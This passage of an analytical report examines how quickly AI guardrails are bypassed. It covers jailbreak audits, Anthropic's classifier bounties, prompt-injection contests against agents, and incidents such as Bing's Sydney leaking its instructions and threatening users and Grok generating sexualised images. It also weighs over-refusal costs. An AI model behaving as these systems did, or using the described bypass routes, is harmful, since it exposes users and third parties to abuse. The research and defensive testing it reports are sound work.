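Meta AI reached its 5% differently, with a filter that cut off 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. The filter would presumably also have blocked people asking innocent questions on these subjects. Steel and colleagues didn't set out to measure false refusals, arguing that competition discourages companies from being too cautious but not from being unsafe. That is a reasonable argument about what regulators should focus on, but without a measure of false refusals, Meta AI's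 5% is not comparable with Claude's 2%.

The filter may explain why Meta AI had looked so much worse half a year earlier, when it helped the supposed 13-year-olds nearly every time, but the tests were too different to be sure.

Repeated attacks with the same goal on the same product also gave different outcomes in 27% of cases, with one succeeding and another failing. This happened half the time for Gemini, and 10% of the time or less for Claude's API model and Meta AI. Some of the variation arose because the attacking program wrote new messages each time. Whatever the cause, it is often worth a user's time to try again on the weaker products.

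A new release could change the results just as unpredictably. Google released a new version of Gemini during the audit, and the researchers repeated the API attacks. The overall success rate hardly changed, going from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks about self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while those about bullying rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. These numbers are small, but the second change is still large enough to notice. Either Google improved one guardrail and damaged another, or the new model had different weaknesses after training. A developer that tests only the subject it has been working on would miss such changes in other subjects.

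The whole audit cost about $42 in fees, or 10 cents per valid attack, not counting the university's own hardware, which ran the attacking model. A regulator, or anyone else with such hardware, could afford to repeat it every week.

### From experts to ordinary users

Put side by side, the tests differ so much that their times and rates can't be ranked on a single scale.

| Test | Subject | Attacker | Time or effort | Result |
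|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, first system | Biological misuse | Expert | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, second system | Biological misuse | Expert | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Davies, one model | Biology, then other subjects | Experts | About 5 hours, then about 10 minutes | Got through on both |
| GAO, four platforms | Bombing or grid attack | Investigators | Under 12 hours each | 4 plans out of 4 |
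| Center for Countering Digital Hate, ten chatbots | Planned violence | Researchers posing as children | 18 scenarios | Help in about 75% of responses |
| Steel and colleagues, four products | Six everyday harms | AI model | Up to 20 turns | 145 of 420 attacks |

The time experts take to get past guardrails is most useful for comparing two systems, as long as the same people attack both and look for the same thing. It is much less useful for predicting how long an ordinary person would take.

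The institute expects that a beginner working alone would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable workaround, and that many would never manage it. Its testers do this work professionally and remember what worked on the last system. Even with a working method, a beginner might not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and the institute warns that its measure of success doesn't capture whether a beginner could use the information.

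But few people work alone. They can copy published workarounds, and software can replace some of the skill. The Canadian audit showed this on everyday subjects by using a freely available model to carry out the attacks. Whether guardrails hold against these users depends mainly on how quickly workarounds spread and how quickly developers close them, which no laboratory can measure in advance.

Large numbers of users can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose ordinary users are a thousand times less efficient than an expert who needs seven hours, so they find one workaround for every 7,000 hours of trying. If a million people each spend one minute trying, that adds up to almost 17,000 hours, enough to find about two workarounds on average. The calculation assumes that beginners have some small chance of success, which may be false for the best-defended subjects, where hardly any would know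 what to try.

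## Public contests and the strongest filters

A large crowd may find workarounds that a few experts miss, so developers also pay outsiders to attack their products. Filters built for one dangerous subject have held up best in these contests. The critics' argument is hardest to apply to these filters, since a filter can work even if the model behind it has unlearned nothing.

Anthropic has published detailed results for filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since developed a design that needs much less computing power.

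### From written rules to a filter

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the filter should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

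A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions on every subject in the list, with both harmless and harmful answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some in the style of known workarounds. Another model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains the filters on all of this, plus harmless questions from contractors. Redwood's contractors had to write their attacks by hand, whereas Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more examples.

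The answer filter has a harder job than the request filter, because users see a reply while the model is still writing it. After each token, the filter estimates the probability (p) that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the reply off as soon as one estimate passes a threshold. What matters is therefore the highest estimate so far:

score after t tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

A single false alarm is enough to stop a long and innocent answer.

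### The private bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a two-month private bounty run through the security company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They had to find one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without guardrails would give. The top prize was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

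Nobody succeeded, though one report appeared to because of a fault in the software around the filter. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report got answers to more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many high-scoring reports had exploited the automatic grader more than the filters, so their scores probably overstate how useful the answers were.

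Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success might not help an amateur much. Suppose a process has ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. A real attacker could try again, or look up a missing step elsewhere.

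The prototype was also unusable. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, nearly all of which must have been harmless.

A second experiment compared the effects of the guardrails by running a random tenth of the participants' requests on several versions of the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because people had often changed their questions to get past the filters. Safety training lowered it only to 14%. Adding the request filter lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The participants had written these requests to attack a filtered product, so the guardrails' relative effects might differ against other attacks. Still, the result supports the critics' case against safety training and weakens their case against filters.

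Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. When the researchers used the same improved methods with the wider rules from the bounty, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the small increase in refusals was partly due to covering a narrower subject.

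These results belong to different systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but only software had attacked the practical version.

### Seven days in public

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours.

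For the first five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four entrants, about one participant in 85, did so on the sixth and seventh days, and they shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another's jailbreak borderline because the method needed changes for some questions and part of an answer supplied in advance. The other two used several separate workarounds, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

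If the contest had ended on the Friday, Anthropic could have reported that no one had broken the filters. The prize money may also have mattered. Anthropic announced it only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic pointed out that its contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow its instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In a released product, it could investigate accounts that kept setting off the filters and patch any weakness it found.

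But real attackers also have some advantages. They have no deadline and no reason to report a workaround they find.

### The 2026 version

The older filters checked the request and the answer separately, so they could miss a reply that was harmful only in the context of the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with one filter that checks both together. This change also weakens one of the impossibility results for filters, which assumes that a filter is given only the reply.

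Two of the workarounds that the team tested against the old filters also made Claude Opus 4 worse at answering difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, so an attacker who gets through may be talking to a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues were only slightly reassured, because the difference between the two workarounds suggests that somebody could find one that weakens the model less.

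Reading both sides cost 50% more computing than the old filters. The team recovered this, and far more, by checking in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger filter. The system then combines the two verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already done most of what it needs. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe and the larger filter also tend to miss different attacks, more so than two ordinary filters would.

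The probe also guards against false alarms by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one suspicious word in an innocent answer counts for less.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid attackers. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

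| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

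The clearest improvement is the saving in computing. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, so developers would find it hard to argue that good filters are too expensive.

The gain in strength is less certain. If the final design were as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results in the last three rows are too close to rank.

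Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from those 19 conversations, and the 0.05% from a month's trial on real traffic in December 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third between the designs in the table.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. If such discoveries happen at random, finding none in that time is compatible with an average of about one every 580 hours. The only high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find.

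Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third design in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is the best reason not to read too much into a bounty that finds nothing, since such a result shows only that its participants failed. Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

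### What a small error rate costs

Even percentages this small can add up to large numbers when many people use a chatbot. Suppose a product receives one million harmless requests a day.

| False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 44% | 440,000 |

Suppose also that ten requests a day come from people who are trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches all ten and has a false refusal rate of 0.1% will block about 101 requests for each one it was meant to stop. A single block is therefore poor evidence against a user, so companies look for accounts that set off the filters repeatedly.

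False refusals do not affect all users equally. A microbiologist might set off a filter for biological weapons every week, while someone planning a holiday never will. If one request in a hundred is about biology and all 500 false refusals at the lowest rate in the table fall on those, biologists have 5% of their requests wrongly refused and everyone else has none. Both of Anthropic's papers are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

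Scientists trying to contain an outbreak need to ask how a pathogen spreads and what makes it more dangerous, and a filter could easily mistake those questions for an attack. OpenAI lets verified professionals through, but this helps only those who have arranged it beforehand.

A developer can always reduce a filter's misses by lowering its threshold for blocking, but this increases false refusals. A better filter reduces both, as Anthropic's did between the prototype and the 2026 version.

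### A contest over everything else

Filters like these cover only a few subjects. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest that tested whether AI agents would follow the rules of the business using them. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The 44 scenarios included leaking private data, writing scams and making forbidden purchases, and participants broke every model on every kind of target.

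Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but the organisers report 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. The 12.7% also combines two kinds of attack. When participants talked to the agent directly, 5.7% of sessions succeeded, and when they hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page, 27.1% did. The second kind, called indirect prompt injection, mostly threatens the agent's user, so only the first resembles a user trying to get round a chatbot's guardrails.

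Claude models resisted best. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the winning attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough to break nearly all of them. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often beat the weaker ones too. An attack written by one skilled person can therefore work against many products, at least until their developers respond.

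All those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up contest on 13 newer models, in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest covered only hidden instructions, and an attack had to escape the user's notice as well as succeed, so we can't tell from these rates how much had improved since the spring.

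Successes rose almost in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas. This is perhaps to be expected, though, since the models did not change and successes won prizes.

Contests have since become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, run with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reflection is also sponsoring a three-week bounty, with other leading developers, for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should be a better test than a simulated business because it includes any extra guardrails the companies have added.

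### How the rules shape the result

An expert team can show how long a skilled person needs to get past a guardrail, while a public contest shows whether anyone in a large and varied crowd can do it, including people no institute would have thought to hire. Contest totals are harder to interpret. Anthropic's 3,700 public hours include beginners' failed attempts as well as the winners' work, so they can't be compared with the UK institute's seven hours. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on their results. A product will look safer if a contest fails to attract such people.

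Money affects who takes part. The private bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour, and the public challenge about $15. Most participants earned nothing. Someone who could sell a workaround, or wanted to keep using it, might reasonably stay away. Paying only the first finder also gives everyone else a reason to stop looking once someone has won the prize.

Short contests can miss attacks that take a long time to develop. One universal jailbreak for the second design in Anthropic's comparison took 100 hours to find, more than almost anyone could spend in a one-week contest. Entering a contest late can instead make a model look weaker. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 Gray Swan contest near the end, when participants had weeks of practice, and the organisers think this may have raised the success rate of attacks on it.

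Scoring matters most. Gray Swan based its payments partly on the number of successes, which encouraged people to collect easy ones. Anthropic wanted a single method that worked on every question. That choice disappointed Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, because a workaround for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Willison has a point. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for an amateur who needs reliable help with every stage of a long process. But a trained chemist may be missing only one answer, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the filters would stop the chemist.

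Anthropic also changed the rules between its tests. For the last two designs in the table, it raised the top prize to $35,000, cut the rewards for less universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice material. The practice material should have led to more successes, but the lower rewards may have led participants to report fewer partial ones. Nobody can separate these effects from the improvement in the filters.

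### Holding back new models

Good filters allow a company to release a model it would otherwise withhold. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with guardrails against high-risk requests in hacking, biology and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, to the public because of the hacking risk. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on the guardrails.

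By November, Anthropic had concluded that its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

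Some coverage confused the pause on releases with Anthropic's separate decision to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The pause was about misuse, and its end depends on the filters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

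In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed risk of disaster. Amodei accepts that the risk will never be zero, but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

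Under that position, a filter that is good enough today could be inadequate in six months. A filter that misses one attack in a thousand will still miss one in a thousand when the model behind it becomes more capable, but each miss will do more harm, so the filter has to improve to keep the danger from growing.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A pause by one company can gain only limited time, however. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival with weaker filters could soon release a model with the same abilities.

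## How quickly users found workarounds in released products

Anyone with an account can keep trying to get round a released product's guardrails, without the rules or end date of a contest or timed attack. The public record of such attempts goes back ten years, but it consists mostly of news reports, which document what happened and when less carefully than experiments do. Much of the recent record concerns image generators, which learn largely from captioned pictures on the internet, so the critics' argument applies to them too.

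| Product | Launch or patch | First reported failure | Interval | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Launched 23 March 2016 | Racist posts the same day | Under 16 hours | Withdrew it |
| ChatGPT | Launched 30 November 2022 | Several workarounds online by 2 December | 2 days at most | Repeated patches |
| Bing chat | Launched 7 February 2023 | User extracted its hidden instructions on 8 February | 1 day | Shortened conversations after ten days |
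| Microsoft Designer | Already in use | Sexual images of Taylor Swift, late January 2024 | Unknown | Changed the tool |
| Grok images | Limited to subscribers on X, 9 January 2026 | Other routes to the tool stayed open | None | Second restriction on 14 January |
| Grok images | Block on undressing real people, 14 January 2026 | Still possible for some users on 26 January | 12 days at most | Limited its image generator to subscribers by 19 March |
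| ChatGPT images | New version, 21 April 2026 | Violent and sexual images in early May | About 2 weeks | Added a safeguard by 18 June |
| ChatGPT images | Safeguard added by 18 June 2026 | Slightly changed request worked, also by 18 June | Not reported | No satisfactory fix by 14 July, according to the testers |

In every case where the time from release to failure is known, it was about two weeks or less. But several of these failures did not involve a workaround, so they are weak evidence of whether guardrails hold against users who look for one.

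### Failures that needed no workaround

Tay is the most famous case but one of the least relevant, because Microsoft designed it to learn from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and some of them set out to teach it slurs. Many of its worst posts repeated what a user had told it to say. Tay composed others itself, including a reply that the Holocaust "was made up". It had a crude guardrail, a set of canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, but this didn't cover other subjects. Tay had posted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft withdrew it. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had already held 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, so Tay's users probably mattered as much as its design.

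Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began praising Hitler in July 2025 because its own developer, then called xAI, had changed its standing instructions. The new instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI later said the change had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. It removed the instructions and apologised.

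The Grok episode supports the critics' earlier premises. A few sentences of instructions could not have taught the model to write antisemitic abuse, so it must already have been able to, and whatever safety training it had was too weak to stop it once the instructions changed. The episode doesn't show how fast users find gaps, because nobody had to defeat a guardrail.

ChatGPT's first weeks are a much fairer test because the model had learned from internet text, OpenAI had trained it to refuse, and users got past the refusals just by sending messages. Two days after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a collection of successful attempts, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. A workaround called DAN appeared on Reddit later that month. By early February 2023, users were sharing a fifth numbered version, written to replace earlier ones that had stopped working well. This is the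 race the critics describe, but ChatGPT had far weaker protection than the best-defended systems of 2025, whose safeguards on biological weapons held for hours against expert testers.

The images of Taylor Swift also test the argument, though less clearly. Microsoft's Designer had filters against sexual images, and members of a Telegram group discussed ways round them. In late January 2024, fake explicit pictures of the singer, apparently made with Microsoft's tools, spread from 4chan and Telegram to X, where one post reached 47 million views before its removal. Microsoft then changed Designer. The most important interval in this case, between the group's first success and that change, is unknown because its members had no reason to tell Microsoft they had got past the filters.

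### Sydney

Microsoft opened its new Bing chat, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Its standing instructions were to call itself Bing and keep its internal name, Sydney, secret. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to reveal both the name and the instructions. Marvin von Hagen did the same a day later, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the leaked text was genuine.

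The leak did little harm. Sydney became notorious for hostile behaviour that users often had not tried to provoke. After a web search turned up von Hagen's posts about it, the chatbot called him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". During a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and insisted that he should leave his marriage. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model.

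Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and made the program end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. This made Sydney much harder to reach, though some users still found ways to bring it back. The changes also prevented long, harmless conversations, and many users complained that the product had become useless. Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 turns.

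A year after the launch, news outlets reported workarounds that made the same chatbot, by then called Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft answered that these were deliberate attempts to get past its filters and "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". Narayanan and colleagues made the same defence of safety training. On the evidence, it was fair by 2024, but it would not have been in February 2023, when people using the service as intended were getting threats.

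In August 2024, Microsoft removed the setting that still let users reach the original model. It had taken about eighteen months to get rid of Sydney, and Microsoft did it by retiring the model rather than by finding a guardrail that worked.

Even that did not remove Sydney from other companies' models. The same month, a user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could write a convincing Sydney rant about Roose. Meta had no part in Bing chat, so its model presumably learned the character from web pages about the scandal in its training data.

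### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. They needed no workaround, because a user could reply to a photograph with a plain request and Grok would post the altered picture in public. On 2 January, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had also published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against its own rules. One analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. By then the company faced a backlash from governments around the world (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

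The first restriction came on 9 January, when most users on X began getting replies from Grok that making or editing images required a paid subscription. But people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The technology site TechSpot reported that even on X the change affected only free users' public requests to the chatbot, because X's website and app offered the same editing tool elsewhere.

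Five days later, X said in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It said it would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. On the same day, Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation, as TechSpot noted.

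Nine reporters who tested Grok found that they hardly needed a workaround to get sexualised images. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how they gave Grok a series of requests and warned it that the people in the pictures did not consent. Grok often complied, even though the warnings gave it a reason to refuse. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) gives what appear to be the counts from this test, with sexualised images produced in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. The fall is small enough to be chance.

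Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) adds that ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests. If they could refuse, Grok's compliance reflects its developer's choices more than any limit on what guardrails can do. The case is therefore weak evidence for the critics' argument, though it is a good example of a company restricting one route to a tool and leaving others open.

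The restrictions had some effect. By early February, Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised pictures on the same scale, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. When a tool has been digitally undressing thousands of people an hour, a patch that reporters can still get past may spare most of the victims. But people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

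### ChatGPT's images

OpenAI's image tool launched with several layers of protection. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on 21 April, describes filters that check the request before the model draws anything, and a monitoring model that checks any pictures the user supplies and then the finished image. OpenAI tested these layers with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures, in both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request first and often turns it into something harmless.

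| OpenAI's test | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated from hostile requests | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on images | 598 | 357 |
| Of these, caught by the check on requests | 529 | 222 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

These figures allow a rough check on whether the layers fail for different reasons. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the request check missed 22.8%. If their misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both. The actual number was 27, so the two layers share some weaknesses but not many. In thinking mode, 58 pictures got past both, very close to the 56 expected if the misses were unrelated.

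Even with a success rate of 99.1%, about one hostile request in 115 produced a forbidden image that both checks missed. A persistent user would have an even chance of getting one after about 80 tries, if attempts were independent and no better than OpenAI's. But people looking for workarounds resend a request once they find one that works, so their own success rate can be very high while the average over thousands of different requests hardly changes.

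Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found such a request within about two weeks. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* explains that in early May it examined a request that was already popular online for producing eerie pictures. With a word or two changed, ChatGPT produced images of torture, sexual abuse and mutilated bodies, though the request had not asked for any of these. (The reports don't name the image model, but the dates suggest Images 2.0.)

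Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and at first received only an automated reply. OpenAI acted after Mindgard took its findings to the BBC, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site. OpenAI then said it had looked into the trend and added safeguards against this type of request. By 18 June, when InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) covered the story, Mindgard was already saying it had found ways round those safeguards too.

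In July, Mindgard wrote that a minor variation on the reported request had been enough to get round the fix, and guessed that OpenAI had added a simple filter without changing the model's underlying tendency. An outsider can't confirm that, but the result is consistent with a patch that covers very little beyond that request. The correction apparently did not spread far to similar cases, and whether corrections do so was one of the points on which Alexander and Yudkowsky seemed to disagree in 2022.

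Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let users make sexualised images of real and invented people. Mindgard discovered the flaw on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published it on 19 February. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the same request and kept getting similar results.

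Two failed patches in six months support the critics' case. Both times, the developer knew what had gone wrong and had good reason to fix it, yet the same small team easily got through again. Filters for image requests are evidently much weaker than Anthropic's filters for chemical weapons, which large groups of people spent weeks testing and found very few ways through. This may be partly because pictures of injury and naked bodies have far more harmless uses than information about chemical weapons.

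### Did the pictures come from the training data?

Mindgard, much like the critics, argues that developers who train a model on offensive pictures can't rely on guardrails to stop it from producing similar ones. As support, it compares ChatGPT with Grok. The same request worked on both, but ChatGPT's pictures looked like crime-scene photographs, while Grok's were closer to horror films and glossy magazines. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a computer scientist at Lancaster University, told Axios that the difference could come from each model's training data (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

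This is plausible. The request specified neither style, so the difference must come from the two products, but they differ in more than their training pictures. Their later training may favour different styles, and a stricter check on finished images could have removed Grok's most realistic results before the testers saw them. Mindgard's comparison can't separate these explanations.

Jim Nightingale, who carried out much of the work, went further and said that a dead woman in one picture "is based on someone", or on several murdered women. That doesn't follow, because a generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without a picture of one in its training data, and it could combine film stills, medical photographs and ordinary portraits into a convincing corpse. A model might therefore still be able to draw a murder even if its developers removed every real photograph of one from the training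 data.

### How long workarounds survive

Single cases can't show how long a typical workaround lasts. The best-known attempt to measure this for language models is *"Do Anything Now"* by Shen, Chen and colleagues, who collected 1,405 workarounds shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets. They sorted these into 131 groups with similar wording, called "communities" in the paper. Most of the workarounds were variations on something older, and 28 user accounts had kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

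Five of the workarounds got past the guardrails of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers tested particular versions of the models, so their results don't show that this workaround succeeded on the public product for that whole period. Still, anyone could have copied it for months, and it worked on the leading models when researchers tried it, which was a serious failure of the guardrails.

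All those models are now out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), by Piet, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how long a patch lasts, although it studies a laboratory filter rather than a company's product. The researchers used ten months of dated conversations between real users and chatbots, some of which contained workarounds. A filter trained only at the start got worse as new workarounds appeared. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own judgements, without new human labels, the share of workarounds it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless request in a thousand wrongly flagged.

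Patches go out of date, but in this study the workarounds changed slowly enough for weekly updates to keep up, which is much more encouraging than the news reports. Most people copy or adapt what others have posted, so a filter trained on last week's workarounds has a good chance of detecting this week's. Such a filter helps less against a truly new method, and it depends on the developer updating it routinely. OpenAI seems to have acted on Mindgard's report only after a journalist called, whereas weekly retraining would have happened without the call.

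A study could settle much of this by recording the date of each fix to current commercial products and retesting the old workaround and close variations every few days. Companies could do this because they know when they changed a filter and which requests it blocked afterwards. Outsiders without those records have to estimate the time between a fix and the next workaround from announcements and press reports.

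### What the public record leaves out

Press reports are a biased sample. If developers made a hundred patches in a year and ten failed within a week, newspapers might report those ten and none of the other ninety. The two-week limit in the table of cases comes from products that became news because they had failed quickly or badly, so it doesn't show how long guardrails usually last.

Failed attempts are occasionally reported. Axios tried Mindgard's request on Grok in July, and Grok repeatedly refused to produce an image. Mindgard had a video of the request working that weekend, and said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be true. A workaround that succeeds once in fifty tries is a much smaller problem than one that always works, and the public can't tell which kind has been found unless reports include the number of attempts. The Grok counts that Malwarebytes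 gives are unusual because they include the number of failed requests.

The people who report workarounds also have interests of their own. Mindgard sells security testing, and its article on ChatGPT and Grok ends with an invitation to download a checklist. OpenAI's decision to add safeguards suggests that the company had found a real weakness, but Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with untested claims, such as Garraghan's suspicion that with more time the same method would produce images that bring "police at your door".

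First reports are also often vague about what users obtained. Pictures are easier to judge than written answers, although newspapers rightly don't print the worst pictures. InternetUA mentions that Mindgard had earlier got erotica, malicious code and instructions for making explosives out of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but doesn't say whether the code ran or whether the instructions were accurate enough to be useful.

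Other biases make guardrails look better than they are. Reporters can measure only the time until someone makes a workaround public, and Mindgard waited seven weeks to disclose its January discovery so that OpenAI could respond. People who want to keep using a workaround, including criminals and state-backed groups, may never publish it. The first success therefore often comes sooner than the record shows, even though the recorded cases are worse than average.

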